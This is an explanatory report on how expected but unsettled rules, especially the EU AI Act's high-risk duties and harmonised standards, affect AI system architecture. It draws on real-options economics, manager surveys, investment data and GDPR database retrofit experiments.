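# How expected but unsettled regulation shapes the design of AI systems

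## What does it mean for a rule to be expected but not yet settled?

A rule is expected but unsettled when people anticipate it but something essential is still open: whether it will exist, when it will apply, whom it will cover, what it will require, or how to show compliance. AI developers work under such rules much of the time, because legislation takes years and they usually choose a system's basic structure near the start of a project. Some wait for the final text, while others practise anticipatory compliance, which means building or changing a system to meet a rule before it is fixed or applies, accepting the risk of guessing wrong.

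The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, shows that a rule can remain expected but unsettled for years. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its most demanding part, a set of duties for "high-risk" systems, still does not apply. Legislators postponed them in July 2026 through an amendment that took effect six days before the duties were due to start.

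### What counts as architecture

Architecture here means the choices about a system's parts and their connections that are hard to change later. This definition excludes much of what users see.

A warning label fails the test because nothing else in the system depends on it. If a rule requires a chatbot to tell people that they are talking to a machine, an engineer can add a sentence saying so, reword it when the guidance changes and remove it if the rule is dropped.

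A data store can be hard to change once a rule arrives. Suppose a company trains software to rank job applicants using several hundred thousand old applications. It merges the files into one table and, to save space, drops the columns that recorded who each applicant was and which employer supplied the file. It then uses the table to make backups, build test sets and train the model. Later, a rule gives applicants a right to deletion or requires the company to document where its training data came from. Adding a delete button will not help, because the company no longer has the identifiers it needs to find every copy of a person's record, and new code cannot recover the discarded information. The company may have to collect data again and retrain the model.

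A retrofit is a change to a finished system to meet a requirement it was not designed for. Its difficulty depends on how many other parts rely on the part being changed, and on whether the missing information still exists anywhere. The same feature can therefore be part of the basic structure of one product and a small addition to another. Logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, is easy to add where every request passes through a single gateway and hard where twenty separate services make decisions. Even where logging is easy to add, a log that starts in 2027 holds nothing about 2026. In the extreme case, called lock-in, switching is so hard that a design stays in place after people would prefer another.

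### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission's *AI Act*, the official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next covers high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, or controlling a safety function in robot-assisted surgery. Transparency duties apply to limited-risk systems but not to minimal-risk ones.

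The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be used in many products. The Commission's 2021 draft did not include this chapter. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). A company that designed a language model to fit the 2021 draft would have missed the part of the law that now matters most to it.

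A system can be high-risk in two ways. A stand-alone system is high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. Other systems are high-risk if they are products that need independent assessment under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. Either way, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the law before it is sold. Depending on the system, the provider does this internally or through a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated.

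Several of these requirements affect a system's architecture. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks. For human oversight, an assessor checks whether an operator can take control at any time during operation and whether the system keeps tamper-evident logs. For robustness, the assessor looks for redundant components that keep the system working when something fails. A developer who leaves these features until the end may have to rebuild the system. The mapping is the researchers' own reading, which they offer as a reference and not as a definitive account of the law.

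| Date | Step in the AI Act's timetable |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment that delays the high-risk duties enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including most transparency duties |
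| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban applies, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

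### Five questions that close at different times

The legislature decides whether a rule will exist, and until it votes, developers have only a proposal to work from. A single duty in a law already in force can also become unsettled again. The 2024 Act requires providers to register certain Annex III systems even when they have concluded that the systems are not high-risk. The Commission proposed abolishing that duty in 2025, but the law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the proposal did not survive the legislative process. Any provider that stopped preparing to register because of the proposal misjudged whether it would pass.

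The date normally stands in the statute, and only another statute can move it.

A rule's scope depends first on statutory definitions, which may be too vague to apply. The Act classes some systems as high-risk because they are "safety components", but legislators conceded in 2026 that providers could not tell from the original definition whether they were covered. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes functions that serve only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation. The new wording is still open to dispute because, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out, a component whose failure would endanger health and safety remains covered. Regulators' guidance narrows such questions further, and courts make the final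 decision.

A rule's requirements usually take longer to become clear. A statute may call for human oversight without specifying the screen, button or staffing that would provide it. Official guidance supplies some of the detail, but it can arrive late. The Commission issued its guidelines on the banned practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. For high-risk systems in regulated products, even the list of applicable duties is unfinished. The Commission may limit AI Act duties where existing product law gives equal protection to the corresponding duties, and it has until 2 August 2027 to adopt measures specifying these cases.

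How to prove compliance is often the last part of a rule to be settled. A company may understand a requirement well and still not know which tests, documents or certificates an authority will accept. Technical standards settle part of this, and the rest depends on the practice of assessors and enforcement authorities. No authority can yet enforce the high-risk duties, so developers have no past decisions to learn from.

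This is why a law can be in force and unsettled at once. Buscemi and colleagues similarly divide doubt about the Act into three kinds. Interpretive doubt is about the meaning and scope of a duty, operational doubt is about how to carry it out in a particular development process, and procedural doubt comes from changing standards, changing guidance and the slow designation of notified bodies. Their scheme takes the Act's existence and dates as given, but the events of 2026 showed that a developer choosing a structure years ahead cannot safely do so.

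### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the European Commission's request, that turns legal requirements into technical specifications. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for the AI Act. Once published by those bodies, a standard gains legal effect only if the Commission reviews it against the Act, is satisfied, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, leaves it to public authorities to disprove compliance.

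This helps designers a great deal because it turns a vague duty into a specification they can build against. Similar-looking standards do not have the same effect. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for organisations that use or develop AI, and it was an obvious choice for companies that wanted to prepare early. The Commission requested a separate European standard because it considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires.

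In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the Commission renewed the request in 2025. Official sources give different dates for the new deadline: the European Parliament's briefing gives August 2025, while slides on the Council of the EU website give August 2026. Most of the standards were unfinished on both dates.

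CEN and CENELEC shortened their standards procedure in October 2025 to save time. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that allows a draft to skip the formal vote if it passes the consultation stage. JTC 21 then starts preparing the next version immediately after publication and addresses the consultation comments in that version. Developers get a text sooner, but they know when it is published that it will be revised.

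So far one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has completed the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026. The Commission's citation of it in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a database of digital regulation. The European Parliament's briefing, updated a week later, describes the other standards as still under development.

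The standards are being completed in an order that doesn't help engineers. EN 18286 concerns how a company organises its work. The standards that bear more directly on a system's structure cover logging, human oversight, cybersecurity, and the quality and governance of datasets. All of these were still drafts in July 2026, according to a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). Access to the drafting is also in dispute. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the process.

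### The delay of 2026

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for systems in products. In November 2025, as part of a wider programme to lighten regulatory burdens, the European Commission (2025) initially proposed tying the start to the availability of standards. The duties would have begun six months (stand-alone systems) or twelve months (products) after the Commission decided that standards or other adequate compliance aids were in place, and no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

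Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and made those latest dates the fixed ones. They said they delayed the rules because the standards and the creation of national authorities were late, which threatened to raise the cost of compliance significantly. A trigger would have made it less likely that duties applied before the means of proving compliance existed, but it might have given developers only six months' notice. Fixed dates let developers plan a release schedule, but some standards may still be missing in December 2027. Under the Regulation, the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time, but the dates apply even if it does not.

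The vote came too late to help much with planning. Parliament adopted its final position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Until then the binding date was 2 August 2026, so a careful developer had to prepare for that date while expecting it to change.

The amendment also clarified a grace period that affects design decisions. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date, in which case the full set of duties applies. If one unit was lawfully sold or put into service in time, later units of the same type and model are also covered, so a provider can keep selling the old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

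### Four sets of rules compared

The same five questions apply to the older regimes that developers of AI systems have had to anticipate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. The review itself was more settled than its treatment of software that changes afterwards. The FDA addresses those changes through the predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes that the agency authorises together with the device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has also faced postponements, and the AI Act's product rules will apply in addition to it.

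A rule's start date and its meaning can be settled at different times. The GDPR took effect on its scheduled date, but its meaning stayed in dispute for years. The EU changed the dates for both its device rules and the AI Act after adopting them. Statutes and official timetables are good evidence of what a developer could have known on a given day, but not of what anyone built.

| What was open | GDPR | US device rules for changing AI software | EU Medical Device Regulation | EU AI Act, high-risk duties |
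|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | From the proposal in January 2012 to adoption in April 2016 | From an FDA discussion paper in April 2019 until Congress gave change plans a legal basis in December 2022 | From the proposal in September 2012 to adoption in April 2017 | From the proposal in April 2021 to adoption in 2024 |
| Date | Fixed in 2016 for 25 May 2018 and never moved | Little in doubt: the legal basis took effect on enactment | Moved in 2020 from May 2020 to May 2021; longer transition for older devices added in 2023 | Moved in July 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028 |
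| Scope | Reach outside the EU unclear until final guidance in November 2019 | Congress excluded some software in 2016; the FDA published its detailed reading in September 2022 | Treatment of software unclear until guidance in October 2019 | "Safety component" redefined in July 2026; borderline cases remain |
| Content | Open after 2018; the EU's top court ruled on pre-ticked consent boxes in October 2019 | Contents of a change plan open until final guidance in December 2024 | Overlap with the AI Act still open; measures due by August 2027 | Most technical standards unfinished in October 2026 |
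| Proof | No EU-wide certification seal until October 2022 | Case by case, as the FDA reviews each plan | First notified body designated only in January 2019 | One standard cited, in October 2026; no enforcement record |

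## When does it pay to build for a rule before it is fixed?

A developer who expects a rule can build for its most likely form now, wait for the final text, or spend a little on a design that will be cheap to adapt later. Economists analyse such choices as real options. A real option is the ability to decide later, when more is known. It is valuable, and keeping it often costs money. A firm can lose it by committing too early or by doing nothing, as when a company discards the identifiers it would need to delete a person's records.

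### Investments that a firm cannot undo

Business schools commonly teach that a firm should invest whenever the present value of a project's expected income at least equals its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains why this rule fails when the firm cannot get its money back and could have waited. His example is a factory that costs $800 to build, costs nothing to run and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

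Building the factory today costs $800 and brings an expected income worth $1,100, so the firm gains $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, half the time it will pay $800 for an income worth $1,650, a gain of $850. The other half of the time it will build nothing and gain nothing. The average gain is $425 next year, which is worth $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more, even after giving up a year's sales, because the firm can avoid building when the price doesn't rise.

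If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of waiting. It should also build at once if it can't realistically wait, for example because a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, ran simulations with parameters they considered reasonable and found that a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the approach in a book that stresses waiting for better, but never complete, information. This fits a rule whose guidance, standards and court decisions arrive over many years.

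A firm that postpones the widget factory has nothing to undo later, but one that postpones a compliance feature usually releases its software anyway, and its engineers then build other parts around the gap. Irreversibility can therefore favour either waiting or building early. A firm cannot recover money spent on the wrong version of a feature, but adding the feature after release can cost several times as much as including it from the start. A developer loses little by waiting to add something that will cost the same later, such as a warning label, so the decision is difficult mainly for architecture.

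### Modular design as a hedge

*The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) applies option theory to the structure of products. In a modular design, engineers divide a product into parts according to a formal plan. The paper distinguishes visible modules, which contain rules that the designers of other parts must follow, from hidden modules, which engineers can change without affecting the rest. If a better version of a hidden module becomes possible, they can swap it in. That freedom is a real option, which engineers lack when every part depends on every other.

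The value of this option depends on how much better a new version might be, how much it costs to try alternatives, and how much of the system depends on the module. To decide whether a modular structure is worth having, Clark and Baldwin add up the modules' option values and subtract the cost of creating the structure. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) lists accommodating future uncertainty as one of modularity's general purposes.

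That work is about technology that improves, but its reasoning also applies to law. The wider the range of forms a rule might take, the more a developer gains from being able to change one part of a system without rebuilding the others. The difference is that an engineer can ignore a better component but must comply with a binding rule by the deadline the law sets.

Suppose a company sells software for deciding loan applications and expects a duty of human oversight that could take one of two forms. Under form A, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Under form B, decisions take effect immediately, but a person must be able to stop the system and reverse what it has done. The company could build an approval queue now and hope for form A. Or it could build a hook, a prepared attachment point, by sending every decision through a single module that for now just passes it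 on. Engineers could later attach either an approval queue or a stop control to that module.

### A worked example

The following costs are illustrative, and the unit is the cost of building the form A feature now.

| Choice | Cost now | Extra cost if A arrives | Extra cost if B arrives | Extra cost if no rule arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build for form A | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
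| Modular hook | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

If B arrives, a company that built for A pays slightly more than one that waited, because it has to remove the approval queue before adding the stop control. Building the hook and completing it later costs 1.6 in total, which is more than building the right feature at the start but about half the cost of a retrofit.

The expected cost of a choice is what the company pays now plus each possible later cost multiplied by its probability. Suppose that form A has a probability of 0.4, form B 0.3 and no rule 0.3:

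- Building for A costs 1 + (0.3 × 3.5) = 2.05.
- Waiting costs 0.7 × 3 = 2.10, because either form requires a retrofit.
- The hook costs 0.4 + (0.7 × 1.2) = 1.24.

The hook is clearly cheapest here, but other probabilities give other answers.

| Probability of A / B / no rule | Build for A | Wait | Hook | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 2.05 | 2.10 | 1.24 | Hook |
| 0.9 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 1.175 | 2.85 | 1.54 | Build |
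| 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.9 | 1.175 | 0.30 | 0.52 | Wait |

A company rarely knows these probabilities precisely, but it may not need to. At these costs, waiting is cheapest if the chance that any rule arrives is below about 22%. Between 22% and 50%, the hook is cheapest, whichever form is likelier. Above 50%, building for A can be cheapest, but only if B is unlikely. Even if some rule is certain to arrive, the hook is cheaper than building for A if B has more than about a 17% chance.

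A developer therefore needs to be confident that a rule will exist, and of what it will require, before building the full feature. The AI Act's high-risk duties are already law, but the standards for logging and human oversight were still drafts in July 2026. Under the costs assumed here, a developer with serious doubts about those drafts should prepare the attachment points and postpone the details. A published final standard would then be a reason to finish the work.

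In the 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 case, the hook's initial cost could rise from 0.4 to about 1.2, more than the cost of the feature itself, before another choice became cheaper. The hook might also fail, for instance if engineers later add decisions that bypass the module, and the company could then face a full retrofit. The hook would still be the cheapest choice unless the chance of such a failure, given that a rule arrives, were above roughly 64%.

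However, no hook can prepare a system for every rule. A module that intercepts decisions, for example, won't help if the final law regulates the model's training data.

### What the example leaves out

Fines make waiting less attractive, but the calculation leaves them out because it assumes that a company always finishes its retrofit on time. If a company that waits has a one-in-five chance of missing the deadline, and missing it costs 5 units in fines and lost sales, the expected cost of waiting in the 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 case rises by 0.7 to 2.80.

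Discounting, by contrast, favours waiting, because money spent later costs less in today's terms. If the later costs fall three years from now and the company discounts them at 10% a year, waiting costs 1.58, building for A costs 1.79 and the hook costs 1.03. The hook is still cheapest, but waiting now costs less than building for A. A postponement strengthens this effect. The EU's 2026 amendment gave providers of stand-alone high-risk systems another 16 months, which favoured those who had not yet spent the money. The grace period for systems already on the market can also help a company that waits, since the company may not have to retrofit at all.

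Companies also try to change the probabilities, which the example treats as fixed. The delay of the AI Act followed sustained industry pressure as well as concern about late guidance, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). A company has a reason to lobby for form A if it has already built for that form, or for delay if it has built nothing.

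Customers may demand a feature before the law requires it. A bank might refuse to buy loan software that lacks an approval queue, whatever the legislature decides. In the 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 case, building for A becomes the cheapest choice if having the feature early adds more than 0.81 units of profit. This assumes that the bank would not accept an empty hook.

### What managers say they would do

A randomised experiment by Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) tested whether information about AI rules changes managers' plans. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* reports the experiment, which offers some evidence on how firms respond when they think about regulation. An earlier working paper by the same team, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), gives the details.

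The team surveyed US managers online in August 2019. It received 2,610 responses and kept 1,245, after excluding people who were not managers, businesses with fewer than 50 employees, and respondents who answered carelessly or implausibly fast. The managers worked in healthcare, retail and wholesale, or the automotive and transport sector. All of them read a short introduction about the spread of AI. The control group then read a text that raised concerns about bias, safety, privacy and transparency without mentioning regulation. The other managers each read about one of four kinds of law:

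- **A general AI law:** the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress under which firms would disclose how they had developed their AI systems and what effects the systems had.
- **Agency rules:** the approach of the federal agency for the manager's own industry, such as the FDA for healthcare.
- **Existing law:** liability for negligence, and employment and civil rights law.
- **Privacy law:** the California Consumer Privacy Act, which was due to take effect in January 2020.

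Managers across the sample planned to use AI in an average of 3.4 business processes the following year. Reading about the general AI law reduced that number by 0.55, or about 16%. The reminder of existing law reduced it by more, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Reading about the privacy law had a significant effect only with the full set of statistical controls. Reading about agency rules had a smaller, non-significant effect.

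Managers who read about the general law also said they would put 3 percentage points more of their AI budget into developing an AI strategy, a category that received about 15% on average. They would take the money mainly from staff training and software purchases. The total AI budget did not change significantly in the full sample. Spending more on planning before committing to a technology fits real options theory, but the survey did not cover system design, so it is unclear whether the extra money would go toward modular structures.

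Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the research team's summary of its published article, reports that all four texts made managers attach more importance to safety. The study measured intentions, not behaviour. The team advises managers to address possible conflicts with regulation very early in investment planning, and to document a system's purpose, its datasets and its results on safety and fairness. Keeping such records is a low-effort way to prepare for a rule before it is fixed, because a developer can use them under many different rules.

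The experiment is weaker evidence about *unsettled* rules than it may appear. Most of the texts about new rules said they would take effect in 2020, which removed one source of doubt. The reminder of existing law also lowered adoption. The researchers attribute this to uncertainty about how old laws apply to AI, but fear of being sued would explain it equally well. Regulation has also become harder for managers to ignore since 2019. When the law firm Littler surveyed 300 US business leaders for its 2026 report, 84% expected changes in AI policy to affect their operations, up from 42% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Policy Concerns Leapfrog DEI Worries in Survey of Executives* (2026). Such leaders would probably learn less from a paragraph about a new bill than managers did in 2019.

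Each text reduced planned adoption by 23% to 28% in retail and wholesale, but none had a significant effect in the automotive and transport sector. The agency text for that sector said the agency wanted to remove unnecessary barriers to innovation, which may explain the weak response to that text but not to the others. The sector also supplied less than a fifth of the sample, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

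The reduction in adoption came mainly from firms with annual revenue below $10 million. The Algorithmic Accountability Act targeted firms with receipts of at least $50 million, or with personal information on more than 1 million consumers, so many of the managers who cut their plans after reading about it probably worked for firms it would not have covered. When firms are unsure whether a rule applies to them, some will wait even if it does not. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* describes a similar reaction in European healthcare. Many providers are postponing AI scribes, which write clinical notes during patient visits, although the law may treat such tools as low-risk.

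### Why some firms invest early

Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that German power companies did not necessarily postpone investments when they were uncertain about the EU's emissions trading scheme, which requires power producers to have allowances for the carbon dioxide they emit. The companies studied made up 80% of the country's power generation industry. The value of a power plant depended partly on rules that legislators had not yet settled, and new information arrived in jumps, much as it has under the AI Act.

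Hoffmann and colleagues trace this to three motives. Some companies wanted to secure resources that would give them a competitive advantage. In option theory terms, a company that expects a rival to take such a resource cannot wait without risking its loss. Some could combine a new investment with resources they already had, which made it more valuable to them than to others. Others were responding to institutional pressure, meaning society's expectations. *Uncertain climate regulations* (2009), a summary from the journal's publisher, describes compliance with social expectations as a driver of investment in the industry. The same investment could serve both commercial and social purposes.

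A case study can identify motives but cannot show how common they are elsewhere, and building a power plant differs greatly from writing software. Still, all three motives could plausibly apply to AI developers. A developer might build early to hire scarce compliance engineers before its competitors do, to reuse a logging system it already needs for debugging, or to reassure a hospital that is nervous about buying AI.

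There is more direct evidence of institutional pressure inside AI companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews several empirical studies in which practitioners used existing and expected regulation to win funding for responsible AI work. They presented the work as a condition for operating in regulated markets rather than an optional ethical exercise. This argument worked particularly well in organisations that already had strong legal and compliance departments.

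An expected rule can therefore lead teams to build early even when the expected costs alone would favour waiting. An engineer who has wanted better logs for years may finally get a manager to pay for them because the AI Act is expected. These studies explain how teams obtain a budget but don't show what they build with it.

### What happened to investment

Investment data record actual behaviour, but they show where money went, not how engineers designed systems. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) review research from several industries in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*. They find mixed evidence on whether regulation itself reduces innovation, but more consistent evidence that uncertainty about regulation delays investment, especially in smaller firms. In one study they cite, the first medical device of a new kind took about a third longer to pass US review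 than later ones. They also report that some firms become more active in policymaking and others make their strategies more flexible, which is the organisational equivalent of a modular design.

Venture investors adapted to the GDPR in a similar way. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, describes a study of 97,717 deals in the United States and the EU between 2014 and 2019. After the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals led by US investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. There was no significant decline in EU deals by EU investors. The fall was steepest for ventures that relied on data, and ventures raising money for the first time lost more than established ones.

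US investors' retreat later eased. The share of European deals that included both US and EU investors rose by 37 percentage points, mainly because US investors joined as junior partners, giving up the lead role to share the risk with a partner who knew the local rules. The GDPR's text had been final for two years when the decline began, so the cost of complying with known duties may explain as much of the decline as uncertainty about what those duties meant.

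Findings on the AI Act are less consistent. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on how regulators and companies learn under the Act, cites five earlier works that link the Act's legal uncertainty to hesitant investment and uneven preparation. But in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) found little sign of an effect in healthcare. Using six years of data, they compared approvals of AI-enabled medical devices, patent filings and venture funding before and after the Act was announced. They found no sustained, statistically significant change except in one dataset, from the OECD, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed.

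This result does not rule out an effect. The EU's Medical Device Regulation began to apply a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate their effects. Medical device makers were also used to demanding reviews, so the prospect of more rules may have changed their plans less than it would have in a lightly regulated industry. A company could even redesign its product completely without changing the number of approvals or patents.

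More recent investment figures are evidence against a general flight from European AI. According to S&P Global (2026), private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU invested $6.8 billion in local AI companies in 2025, 83.3% more than in 2024. The number of deals fell from 438 to 392, so the average deal roughly doubled, from about $8.5 million to $17 million. Investors may have preferred larger companies because those can better absorb a change in the rules, but the same totals could also result from a general rush to put more money into a few promising AI companies.

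## How did developers redesign data systems for the GDPR?

Several sources give closer evidence than investment totals of how engineers changed their systems for the GDPR. Computer scientists have modified working databases to meet the law and measured the effect on performance, economists have tracked how much data firms kept, and regulators have asked hundreds of organisations how they delete records. The database experiments are the most direct evidence on architecture. They show what a redesign involves, but because they took place in laboratories, they do not show how many companies carried one out.

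### Two years' notice

Between April 2016 and May 2018, developers could use the GDPR's final text to prepare for it. The regulation gave people rights to see, correct, transfer and erase their data and to object to its use. It also set fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The GDPR left open how a system had to behave. Article 17 requires a controller (the organisation that collects and uses the data) to erase a person's data on request "without undue delay", unless an exception applies. The controller has a month to respond, but the law sets no deadline for removing every copy from logs and back-ups.

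Many companies seem to have started late. *Analyzing the Impact of GDPR on Storage Systems* (Shah, Banakar and colleagues, 2019) cites a May 2017 forecast by the research firm Gartner that fewer than half of the affected companies would comply by the end of 2018. Cloud-computing records analysed in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) also show little sign that EU firms changed how much data they stored before May 2018. Some firms may still have redesigned their systems early, since a firm can reorganise a database without changing how much data it holds.

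Instapaper, Klout and Unroll.me avoided redesigning their systems by ending service in Europe, according to *Understanding and Benchmarking the Impact of GDPR on Database Systems* (Shastri, Banakar and colleagues, 2020).

### Article 25: a goal without a technique

Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design and by default, is the article that most directly concerns system architecture. It requires controllers to adopt "appropriate technical and organizational measures", taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the risks. By default, a system must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people.

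Critics often object that the GDPR's requirement for "appropriate" measures sets a goal without specifying a technique. An engineer can test whether a database responds within ten milliseconds, but not whether its design is "appropriate". As Demirer and colleagues point out, each firm has to decide for itself which measures to take. Following a strict interpretation also costs the firm more, which gives it a reason to prefer a loose one.

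The defence of the GDPR's vagueness is that a law listing the best techniques of 2016 would have aged badly. Shastri and colleagues describe the vagueness as intentional, to leave room for new technology, though they add that it confuses developers. Because the law refers to the state of the art, the standard can also rise after a system is finished, so a design that was adequate in 2018 may need changes later even if nobody amends the law.

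Article 25 also conflicts with ordinary engineering habits. Database designers try to make systems fast, cheap and reliable, so they keep extra copies, delay deletion and avoid unnecessary writes to disk. Each habit makes it harder to control or erase personal data.

### From legal articles to storage features

Shah and colleagues counted 31 of the GDPR's 99 articles that bear on data storage and translated them into six features that a storage system would need.

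| Feature | Main articles | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Timely deletion | 5, 17 | Attach an expiry time to personal data and remove it everywhere when the time comes or the person asks |
| Monitoring and logging | 30, 33, 34 | Keep a trail of operations, including reads and changes to access rights |
| Indexing by metadata | 5, 15, 20, 21 | Find all records that belong to one person or serve one purpose |
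| Access control | 25, 32 | Limit who can use a record, for what purpose and for how long |
| Encryption | 25, 32 | Protect data both on disk and in transit |
| Location management | 46 | Find and control where data physically sits |

Several of these features depend on metadata, which is information about a record rather than its content. Shastri and colleagues identify seven kinds that a company must keep with each item of personal data:

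- the purposes for which the company may use it
- the date on which it expires
- the uses to which the person has objected
- a trail of who has used it
- where it came from and who else has received it
- whether it plays a part in automated decisions
- the person it concerns

Their example is a telephone number that a company may use for advertising and for two-factor authentication, which confirms logins with a code. The number's metadata records these permitted uses, its owner (a user called "neo") and its expiry after 90 days. If neo objects to advertising, the database must withhold the number from the advertising software but still supply it to the login software. Because the database has to check the metadata before it returns the number, the company can't save money by moving the metadata to slow, cheap storage.

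A company can use one set of metadata for closely related items, such as the GPS points of one person's journey. But the researchers argue that it cannot keep just one set per person, because a person's data may serve different purposes and expire at different times.

Logging changes the system's work most. An ordinary database can return a record without changing anything on disk. But after a data breach, the company must report how many people it affected and which kinds of records it exposed. To work this out reliably, the company needs to know which records someone read, so the database must also write a log entry each time it returns a record.

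This is an inference from the law, which does not explicitly require it. Article 30 requires records of processing activities, and a company could argue that a general description of its activities is enough. Similarly, Shah and colleagues treat encryption as mandatory, but Article 32 requires "appropriate" security measures.

### Retrofitting Redis

Shah and colleagues tested these features on Redis, a widely used database that keeps data in memory for speed. Adding them took about 120 lines of code and configuration.

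Redis already kept a file of operations that changed data, which it used to recover after a crash. The team extended this file to include reads. When Redis had to save each log entry to disk before going on, it completed only about 5% as many operations per second as it had originally. When it saved the entries once a second, it completed about 30% as many, but a crash could destroy up to a second of the log.

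Deletion posed a different problem because Redis doesn't remove items as soon as they expire. A developer can set an expiry time for each key, the label under which Redis stores an item. Ten times a second, Redis picks 20 random keys that have an expiry time and deletes any that have expired. If at least five have expired, it repeats the search immediately. Otherwise it waits for the next round.

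The researchers filled the database with keys, a fifth of which expired after five minutes and the rest after five days. A random sample of 20 keys then contained about four expired ones on average, just below the number that would trigger another search. As Redis removed expired keys, those that remained became harder to find. With 128,000 keys in the database, clearing the roughly 25,000 expired ones took nearly three hours. When the researchers changed Redis to check the whole list, it removed expired keys in under a second, even with a million keys.

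But the deleted items remained in the recovery file until Redis next rewrote it. The researchers suggest rewriting the file every hour to limit how long deleted items stay there. A developer who checked only the main database would have missed this second copy.

### Three databases compared

The same group then built GDPRbench, a set of standard tests for databases that hold personal data. Shastri and colleagues applied it to Redis, the open-source database PostgreSQL, and a commercial database they call System-C because its licence barred them from publishing results under its real name. Adapting and testing all three took about two person-months.

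With the new features, Redis ran five times slower on ordinary workloads, PostgreSQL two times slower and System-C two to three times slower. Logging caused most of the slowdown. It slowed Redis by about 70% even with the once-a-second setting, while the faster deletion routine slowed it by about 20% and encryption by about 10%.

How much encryption slows a system depends heavily on how it is implemented. In the earlier experiment, encryption alone cut Redis's throughput to about a third, mostly because the added software reduced network bandwidth from 44 to 4.9 gigabits per second. The later test used different hardware and a newer version of Redis.

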